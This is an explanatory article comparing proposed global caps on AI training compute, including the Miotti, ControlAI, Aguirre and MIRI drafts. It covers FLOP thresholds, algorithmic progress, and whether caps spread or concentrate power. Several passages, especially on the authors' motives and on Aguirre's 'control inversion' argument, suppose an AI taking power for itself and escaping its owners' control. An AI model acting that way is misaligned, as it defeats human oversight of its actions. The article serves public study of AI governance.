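# Global compute caps, monitored data centers and the concentration of power

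## The proposals and two ways power could concentrate

A global compute cap is a legal limit, binding in every country, on the amount of computation anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who fear superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) have drafted several such caps. Some would also require owners of advanced AI chips to keep them in data centers open to inspectors. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

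A working cap would stop any company or country from pulling far ahead of the rest, which ought to spread power. But enforcing it would require inspectors, permits, sanctions and, as a last resort, force, which would give the enforcers a good deal of power. No government has adopted a global cap, so nobody has yet seen which effect is larger.

### Training, inference and the chips they need

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes how developers train a network. They score its output on a task, work out which small changes to the weights would raise the score, make those changes, and repeat the cycle a huge number of times. Using the trained network to produce answers is called inference.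 Training and inference both require compute, which means computing power and also the chips that supply it.

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or a multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it performs per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre estimates that training the large commercial models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that the same work would take around a billion years if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest.

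Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in a few months takes thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, which MIRI uses as its unit of capacity, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so a single H100 would need some 320 years. A developer who wants to finish in three months needs about 1,300 of them at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and at half speed the developer would need 2,600, or 26,000 for 10^26 FLOP. The chips also need very fast links between them, which is why developers gather them in large data centers. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement gives a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so 2,600 would cost about $80 million. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute, since an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

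Each use of a trained model (inference) takes far less computation than training it. Aguirre assumes that the original GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced, and that about seven tokens a second would keep pace with human thought. Three or four H100s could run it at that speed. Most of the proposals aim first at training because a government can look for a cluster of thousands of chips far more easily than for a handful. But the gap between training and inference has narrowed. Newer models generate long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of one reasoning test, which is between twelve days and four months of one H100's time. He would therefore limit the speed of inference as well as the size of training runs.

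Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD and Google design smaller shares. Nearly all the designs go to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which etches the chips with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. MIRI identifies another bottleneck in high-bandwidth memory, which every such chip contains. Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium. Large quantities of AI hardware are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, so a government can count them, whereas anyone can copy software and send it across borders at no cost.

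That scarcity makes a global cap conceivable. It also means that whoever can give orders to those few firms already has leverage over everyone else's AI, even without a treaty.

### Four proposals, 2023 to 2026

The oldest of the four is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti wrote while at Conjecture, an AI company. It borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would agree not to build or use any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of compute, for civilian or military ends, and would regulate systems above a lower threshold. They would also report where their large stocks of chips are. The draft leaves much of the rest for later. The parties would negotiate "in good faith" over an agency to verify compliance, and this agency could lift the moratorium once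 it had compelling evidence that it could itself build human-level AI safely. The article on sharing the benefits of AI is a single sentence that sets out no mechanism for doing so.

Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, and Miotti discussed it on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes a three-phase response meant to hold for at least twenty years. First, countries pass laws and create institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Next, international bodies keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Humanity turns to the science needed for powerful AI under human control only after that. The plan calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed" because of the dangers of unilateral imposition, so it took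 some account of who holds power from the start.

Aguirre, who teaches at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025. He wants to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to develop controllable tools instead. He proposes capping compute, tracking it, holding the makers of the riskiest systems strictly liable, and setting safety standards that tighten with capability. He would rely heavily on security features inside the chips. As an example of how to begin, he describes the US executive branch asking companies to pause, then pressing other countries to follow. He argues that a hard limit would not require mass surveillance because it needs the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

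MIRI's agreement is the longest and most specific of the proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version in July 2026. The coalition would cap training, locate and monitor the world's AI chips, restrict some AI research, and use sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber and military action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. The halt could last decades. The proposal lists its drawbacks as the loss of beneficial uses of AI, the surrender of the American lead, the exposure of secrets to inspectors, losses for industry and financial markets, and some new "pathways for authoritarian risk".

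A newer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, overlaps with these. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 its six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for stretching the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Larsen and Kokotajlo had both commented on drafts of MIRI's agreement. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040 and use the time partly to spread the technology's power widely.

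### Power from a lead and power from enforcement

A lead is one actor's advantage in AI capability over the next most capable actor. An actor whose lead is large enough that rivals cannot resist it gains power over them without needing legal authority. It could be a company whose systems do most of the world's paid work, or a state whose AI finds a way around every other state's defenses. Scher and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it. They argue that perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in existence. They don't explain how they arrived at that number, and it depends on the company making the system obey, which they consider unlikely.

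Aguirre doubts that this extreme case can happen. He thinks superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it, and that a person in charge of one would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, with bylaws that order the company to do what the fern wants. He does expect weaker systems to concentrate economic and political power in a few giant companies. So the two proposals agree that a large lead short of superintelligence is dangerous, but differ on what would happen beyond that point. If an AI strong enough to dominate the world would not obey its owner, a race to build one would end with no human ruler, and a cap that prevented the race would save people from something worse than an unequal distribution of power.

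Enforcement gives power to those who run the limits, namely the states that write, verify and enforce a cap (the enforcing coalition), their inspectors, and the officials who grant or refuse permission to compute. They can hold this power even when nobody has a lead. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement could serve authoritarian abuse, including centralizing AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. Aguirre admits that within one country his scheme looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", but he thinks this is far safer than a merger between a government and the leading AI companies, which would nationalize the most powerful software.

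A proposal in Aguirre's essay shows how a single measure can reduce one kind of concentration while increasing the other. Manufacturers could build AI chips that work only while they receive fresh permits from a "governor", each good for a small amount of training or inference. If a company a year ahead of its rivals planned a training run above the cap, the governor would withhold the permit and the rivals could catch up. But even if everyone had equally capable AI, one office could turn off everyone's, and it could use that power to retaliate against a newspaper or a small country.

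Aguirre notes that the governor would by default be the company that sells the chips. But engineers could make each permit depend on signatures from a minimum number of a larger group of governors, so that several parties share control. The cap on training would be equally tight in both cases, but the power that comes from enforcing it would belong to one company in the first and be shared in the second. A single verdict on "compute caps" is therefore of limited use, and the details of each part of a regime deserve separate attention.

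The same countries could also hold both forms of power. The United States and China are furthest ahead in AI, and in MIRI's draft they would be the first members of the governing council. They would give up the prospect of a large lead in AI but gain a different advantage over everyone else. Whether a third country would be better off depends on what would happen without the agreement. Scher and colleagues compare their agreement with the present race, in which a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight, and judge that a halt carries less authoritarian risk. The comparison would be closer if the alternative were a modest licensing system in each country that kept any lead small and left the chips where they are. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for a different reason: nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so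 in their view a licence could not make it safe.

Others who favor restraint are less sure of the balance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a case for using the narrow chip supply chain as leverage, but its author worries most that many international versions of this method "tend to concentrate power".

### Why the authors want a cap

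The distribution of power is a secondary concern in all four proposals, though some give it more weight than others. Their main concern is that people will lose control to a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that their primary motives for a halt are concerns about AI takeover and about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They also mention extreme concentrations of power, through mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, but put these among the catastrophes that humanity would probably survive. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same emphasis, and its first article would have each party renounce superintelligence "by any means". Miotti's preamble is about catastrophe, with the race between countries and corporations as a cause of it.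 Aguirre gives power the most weight. He puts its concentration first in his list of threats, but still rests his case for closing the gates on the claim that nobody could control the AI behind them.

An author who believes that one secret project could kill everyone will accept a strong, fast enforcer and worry less about how it behaves. Scher and colleagues defend their small council on the ground that an agreement is quicker to change when fewer parties must consent. Someone who cared mainly about equality between states would probably have started with a larger council and worried about speed afterwards. The effects on power are just as real whatever the motive, but the fear of a secret project leads the drafts to cover evasion more thoroughly than abuse by enforcers. Readers have to work out many of the consequences for power from the proposed rules and institutions.

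No such regime has ever operated, so nobody can check those consequences against experience. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but still write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The available evidence is the text of the drafts, arithmetic about chips and FLOP, and the record of older agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. That record is evidence about how states inspect one another and how strong states treat weak ones, but the comparison is limited because, unlike AI, enriched uranium was never something that hospitals, banks and schools wanted to use every day.

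## How a training cap works and wears out

A training cap is a limit on the computation used to train a model, together with a rule for counting that computation. Across the proposals, the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, and the lowest is below the computation used to train models that people already use. Any cap that is strict at first becomes loose within a few years, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The enforcing coalition can then lower the cap, which puts more people under its rules, or restrict research into more efficient training.

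### Where each proposal draws the line

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold, and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have to report it and get approval first, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below that level would not need approval.

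In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) Developers would report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s to a regulator. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* gives no FLOP figures, but a separate policy brief from ControlAI proposes licences for developers who train above 10^25 FLOP and for data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s.

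| Proposal | Limits on training | Limits on speed | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | None | Compute needed to develop the system, in 32-bit operations |
| ControlAI (policy brief) | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Licence for data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s | Compute used to train the model |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; reporting above 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting above 10^18 | Every computation that feeds an output |
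| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; approval above 10^22 | None, but more than 16 linked H100-equivalents must sit in a declared facility | Each training run, in 16-bit equivalents or actual operations, whichever is higher |

The proposed limits would affect developers of different sizes. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars. At the same prices, a run at the Monitored Threshold would cost about $10,000, which a university laboratory or small company could easily afford. Aguirre's ceiling would affect only the largest firms. A cluster running at his speed limit would contain about 100,000 H100s and need 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used to train a model when he published the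 ceiling in March 2025.

Many existing models already exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models. Many developers have published their models' weights, so nobody could take them back, but a government could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower limit on post-training. Miotti's draft sets the same ceiling but would ban developing, possessing or using any system above it. Applied literally, it would require states to withdraw dozens of models that businesses and private users rely on.

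### What counts toward the limit

Two developers could do the same work and report different totals unless the treaty fixes how to count operations. One difficulty is that chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the shorter formats are faster but less precise. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that nobody could lower a total by changing format. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and includes no conversion rule in his definitions, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic would contain no FLOP if the definition were read literally.

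It is harder to decide where a training run begins and ends. Scher and colleagues define a run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including initial training on large datasets, later fine-tuning on narrower data, and large searches that train many variants to find good settings. They count each run separately. Aguirre wants to count all the computation that contributed to a model. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he defines a "compute causal graph" containing every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given output. The count goes back through the model's training, the preparation of its data and any other AI that produced part of the data. It stops where a human has made a significant change to the input.

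If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the two rules could give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP having it write training material, and trains a second model on that material with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. This technique, called distillation, passes much of the first model's ability to the second. MIRI's rule would allow the second model, because each training run is below the ceiling and writing the material doesn't count, since it changed no parameters. Aguirre's rule would forbid it, because all three steps count toward the second model's total of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

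MIRI's draft has other protections in this case. Both runs exceed 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would see the code and data and could refuse permission. Chains of small runs are harder to regulate, because the definitions leave unclear whether the compute from successive rounds of post-training on one model is added together. A developer could keep each round just under 10^22 FLOP and never ask for approval.

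Aguirre's rule is stricter about ancestry, but if a company trains many models and a person discards most of them, the discarded ones do not count toward the total of the model that remains. A rich company could train fifty models just below the cap and keep the best, while a poorer one could afford only one.

Someone would have to decide whether a person's edit was significant enough to restart the count, or whether two runs should count as one. Aguirre would have a standards body write a detailed technical rule, starting in the United States with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He would later require chips to produce cryptographic proof of how much computing they had done. These measures would leave much less room for false reports, but an official would still have to interpret the rule, and that interpretation could determine whether a company near the limit was allowed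 to release a product.

### Why limit computation when the danger is capability

A training cap limits compute as a proxy for what the trained system can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit abilities directly, but no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A rule that applied only after training would come too late if the model turned out to be dangerous. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks cost, so small projects rarely exceed a high cap by accident.

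The connection to capability is much weaker. MIRI describes it as rough, since a model with better data and methods can outperform one that took more FLOP to train. Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small experiments, to predict how much a model's error will fall as they add compute. This error measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and developers can't tell from it whether the model can design a virus or do AI research. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same. Aguirre calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool" because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

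How much this matters depends on whether the number is a filter or a ceiling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar threshold, above which developers would face strict oversight. If a filter is set wrong, regulators examine some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but they can correct it later. A ceiling set wrong forbids useful systems or permits the system that the treaty exists to prevent.

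MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP would be enough for superintelligence. Adopting its thresholds would mean betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the methods available before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards, since nobody inspects runs below that size. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI chooses a low ceiling, and it compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance.

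That reasoning is persuasive only if loss of control is a real possibility at something near present scales. Someone who thinks superintelligence would need far more compute, or a discovery unrelated to scale, would see a million-dollar ceiling as a large sacrifice for little safety. Aguirre's ceiling involves a much smaller sacrifice at first, but it allows training runs ten to a hundred times larger than those behind the big commercial models of early 2025. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, so he relies on legal liability and safety licences for systems below the limit.

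### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI chose its thresholds together with its limit on unregistered chips. A group of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the declared facilities. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the shortest time in which someone could reach it on chips that nobody monitors:

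| Threshold | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues get the same figures, 7.3 days and two years, under more realistic assumptions. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles their speed, but do useful work only half the time, so the two adjustments cancel.

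The rules differ in how much hardware and time it would take to break them. A small group could easily break the requirement for approval with a week's work on half a million dollars' worth of chips, and the authors accept this. The ban on large runs is much harder to break. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered, though it also doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 chips. The limit on post-training falls between these two, since a group with 16 hidden chips could take a model with public weights and reach the limit in ten weeks.

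The same arithmetic partly closes the gap left by chains of small runs. On 16 chips, a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP take as long as one run of 10^24. But the two-year figure assumes that hidden groups of chips cannot work together. If someone could train one model across ten separate sets of 16 chips without losing speed, the time would fall to 73 days. The need for very fast links between chips is currently an obstacle, and the research that Scher and colleagues want to restrict includes work on training methods that would work across scattered sites.

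### How better methods loosen a fixed cap

Older arms treaties also used numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which is a fixed amount of energy. But the capability a developer gets from a FLOP rises as methods improve, a trend known in the proposals as algorithmic progress.

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and measuring how many operations successive models needed to reach it. Scher and colleagues take their rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, in which the requirement falls about threefold each year. MIRI adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend but gives no number for it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* cites a slower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.5-fold each year.

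These figures are uncertain. They describe performance on particular tests, and an improvement in method may help some abilities more than others. An average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The past rates also come from a period when nobody limited the size of experiments. Under a cap, progress might slow because researchers could no longer test ideas at full scale, or speed up because the cap would reward anyone who found a more efficient method.

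If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a cap that starts at C must fall to C/r^t after t years to keep capability constant. A hundredfold fall, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, therefore takes ln(100)/ln(r) years. The table gives this time for the threefold rate and for three faster rates, which are assumptions included to show how sensitive the answer is to the rate. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s could reach the same capability in a three-month run of about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

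| Annual fall in compute needed | Cap must fall from 10^24 to 10^22 after | 16 H100s reach the original capability in three months after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 23 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 14 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 6 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, threefold a year, MIRI's margin disappears early. MIRI imagines that the agreement would take effect one or two years after the time of writing. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took between 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-V3 lies at the lower end of that range, so although MIRI set the cap below the leading models of 2025, it could permit a new model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 on the day it took effect. Two to four years after the time of writing, a legal run could match the large commercial models of early 2025.

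Faster chips also make a training run cheaper and easier to hide, though they don't change how many FLOP it contains. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre cites a fall of about 30% a year in the cost of a given level of performance, and expects his controls to cover smaller and smaller clusters, eventually down to single processors. A system meant for a handful of companies would then affect many ordinary buyers.

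The drafters knew that their caps would loosen. Miotti includes a yearly conference to review the thresholds, explicitly because dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, and MIRI's thresholds are adjustable as well. But a yearly conference would always be late. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same cap would allow three times as much effective compute by the next meeting, and at a sixteenfold rate it would allow sixteen times as much.

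Enforcement also becomes more intrusive each time the cap is lowered, because inspectors must monitor smaller chip clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that the size at which monitoring begins would also have to shrink threefold a year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. After about four and a half years it would reach a tenth of an H100, roughly the capacity of the strongest gaming graphics cards. An authority that began by approving the work of companies and universities would by then need to know what people were doing on their own computers.

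### Why MIRI adds a ban on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap cannot last unless research slows down. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. If the cap cannot keep falling, the remaining option is to keep it from loosening by restricting research that makes training more efficient. They say they dislike this but consider it necessary.

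Scher and colleagues' argument also rests on the possibility of sudden advances. Steady threefold progress would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a single discovery like the transformer could arrive with little warning, and some method unlike present neural networks might need far less computation from the start. They also observe that people learn from much less data than current AI systems need, and take this as a sign that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

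The proposed ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or much cheaper to train, and training methods designed to evade the thresholds. It would also cover better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a new method that appeared in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. Checking on researchers would require interviews and employment records, which raise civil liberties questions beyond any raised by the cap.

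The cap and the ban therefore depend on each other. MIRI says that compute tracks capability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", so its case for counting FLOP relies partly on the success of the research ban. If algorithmic research continues despite the ban, the thresholds can become misleading even while every developer complies with them. MIRI hopes that monitoring medium-sized runs would reveal how far methods had advanced, but inspectors would never see a method that worked below 10^22 FLOP. A commenter on the summary of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, likewise thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centers does not easily stop improvements in algorithms.

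In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that training caps "may also become less relevant (or need to be even tighter)" as algorithms advance, and he does not make a research ban part of his plan. He says a computation limit would not be useful for very long if the 2.5-fold rate for image recognition held for the most capable systems. He thinks the world might then need rules based directly on risk or capability, and that the caps would meanwhile have given it valuable time.

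The disagreement is largely about how long the cap has to last. For MIRI that could be decades, while Aguirre expects other rules to take over within years, so his plan can do without a research ban. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year for twenty years, it would drop by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and a single H100 could do the equivalent of a 10^24 run in less than a second. Progress would surely meet limits long before then, but even a small part of that reduction would defeat a fixed cap. If the other rules were not ready, or if regulators could not measure capability well enough to write them, Aguirre would face the same choice as MIRI between repeatedly lowering the cap and restricting research.

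### Capability gained after training

A limit on training also depends on a model's abilities being largely settled when training ends. This is less true of newer systems, which can solve harder problems by doing more computation when someone uses them. OpenAI's o3 may have used 10^22 FLOP on one puzzle, which equals MIRI's Monitored Threshold. None of that computation would count toward a training limit, because answering a question does not change the model's parameters.

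Users can also improve a model's results without retraining it, by changing their instructions or connecting it to other software. Miotti lists new prompting techniques among the reasons dangerous AI will need less compute. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but in their commentary they want the research ban to cover better inference algorithms. A discovery that made existing models much more capable when they are run would apply to every older model that people could legally keep.

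Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing early signs, beginning with OpenAI's reasoning models, that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They judge that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, partly because, in their view, the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgment needs to be reassessed. If an existing model could do dangerous research by itself, a ban on training larger ones would come too late to contain it.

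Aguirre's speed limit applies directly to inference, but its starting level is generous. On his figures for the original GPT-4, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would let a single system produce about 25,000 streams of text at once, each at the speed of human thought. It would let o3 finish its most expensive puzzle in under two minutes. His method of counting computation may be the tighter constraint in some cases. In *Keep the Future Human*, each output's total includes the computation of the outputs that led to it, so an AI agent that built on its own work without significant human input would keep adding to its total. Running at the speed limit, it would use up the allowance of 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

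To enforce either rule, inspectors would need to track what the models were doing, for whom and for how long, as well as how many chips a company owns and whether it is training a model on them. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures", and cite this as a reason to stop training early, while governments can still leave everyday use of AI mostly alone.

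## What a cap does to the gap between leaders and followers

If governments could keep a training cap effective over time, nobody could legally get ahead by training ever larger models, and followers could train up to the same limit as the leader. This is the main argument that a cap spreads power. How much the gap would shrink depends partly on the level of the cap. A high cap lets followers catch up over several years, while a low one makes new models equal at once but lets leaders keep the models they have already trained. Leaders would also keep advantages unrelated to the size of a training run, including most of the world's chips.

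### Denying everyone the prize

Scher and colleagues estimate that 1 to 10 people might control an obedient superintelligence, in reply to critics who say that the agreement itself would help authoritarian governments. A group that small might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could match, and few mechanisms exist to stop it from making that power permanent. Under the agreement nobody would build the system, so nobody would hold that power, and governments would have time to create institutions to govern it.

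The range of 1 to 10 is a guess about how many people would give the orders. A board or a court might enlarge the group, and a government that seized the system might reduce it to one person. But small groups already run large companies and armies, so the argument also depends on a lead too large for any outsider to resist. Current leads are much smaller. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

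A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the state with better AI develops the next generation faster, and others may find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continues. Suppose the leader's systems one day make research ten times as fast, and the nearest rival reaches the same point seven months later. By then the leader would have made as much progress as it used to make in seventy months, so the rival would be almost six years behind at the old pace of research. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and a shortage of chips for experiments might keep the real speed-up much smaller. Still, someone who expects such a loop has good reason to want everyone to stop before it begins.

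The claim that an obedient superintelligence would make its owner supreme also makes a cap harder to negotiate because, if it is true, the current leader gives up more than anyone else by agreeing not to build one. A president or chief executive who expected to be among the ten might even see it as a reason to hurry.

Aguirre argues that the leader has much less to give up. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he writes that a race between the United States and China would only determine which nation "superintelligence gets first". The newsletter Import AI quotes his later essay *Control Inversion*, which argues that AI gives less power and absorbs more as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. An owner would gain from better AI up to some point, but after that would be in conflict with something faster and more capable than any human institution.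 Aguirre therefore calls the race self-defeating.

How a cap affects the concentration of power depends on whether a superintelligence would obey its owners. If it would, a cap protects everyone else from them. If it would take power for itself, a cap protects the owners too, but it does not make anyone more equal. Aguirre allows for both outcomes, writing that AGI under corporate or government control would concentrate power in those corporations or governments, and that "free" AGI would concentrate it in itself.

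In either case, the cap prevents a future concentration of power without reducing the power anyone holds now. Followers would also want to know whether the present gap would close.

### A 125-fold gap under two caps

A simple model shows part of a cap's effect. Suppose the leader's largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a common outside estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Suppose the follower's used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues use for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The leader has used 125 times as much compute as the follower.

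Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold each year. If both developers grew 4.5-fold a year without a cap, the leader's largest run would stay 125 times the size of the follower's. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, the leader could only double its largest run, reaching the cap in about five and a half months. The follower could increase its largest run 250-fold, reaching the cap in about three years and eight months.

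| Years after the cap begins | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 125 |
| 1 | 10^27 (at the cap) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 56 |
| 2 | 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10^27 | 10^27 (at the cap) | 1 |

A cap closes the gap only if the follower can afford to keep scaling up. Performing 10^27 FLOP in three months takes about 256,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, which would cost $8 billion at MIRI's price of $500,000 for sixteen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the run would occupy 1.5% of it. A country with a thousandth of the world's chips would need almost four years for the same run even if it used every chip it had, so the right to train at 10^27 FLOP would have little value to it.

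Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same country could finish a maximum-size run in a day and a half. New training runs would become equal in size almost everywhere, because the leader's next run would have to be 500 times smaller than its last and the follower's four times smaller. But the leader would still have the model it trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's article on training does not require the owner to share that model, and would let the owner keep improving it with post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

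If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a new run of 10^24 FLOP would match this older model after about five years and eight months. If the research ban worked, the wait would be longer, and if it stopped algorithmic progress completely, nobody would ever legally catch up. So the ban that keeps MIRI's cap effective would also preserve the lead of whoever had the best model when the agreement began. Miotti's rule against using any model above the ceiling would remove that lead. Without such a rule, followers could still use models with published weights, if these were good enough.

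The ratio of compute probably exaggerates the gap in ability. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a factor of 125 equals more than three years of scaling, but Finke puts the gap between the two countries at seven months. Some of the difference arises because the two models in the example came out six months apart. Better data also matters a lot. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with little more than a ninetieth of the parameters, because its developers pruned and cleaned the training data. A follower might close much of the gap without any cap, and a cap on compute would not stop a leader from using the same methods.

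These figures are also from 2025. If the leader's compute kept growing at 4.5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026. Aguirre's starting cap would then work more like MIRI's. New runs would have to be smaller than those behind the largest existing models, and the owners of those models would have an advantage that nobody could match by spending more on training.

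The leaders might not accept followers catching up. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for one training run at the limit, which would put it roughly level with the members. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took that long, and writes that members should at least have time to stay ahead of the newcomer. If members withdrew for this reason, the cap would equalize the members, but outsiders would gain from it only until they became serious competitors.

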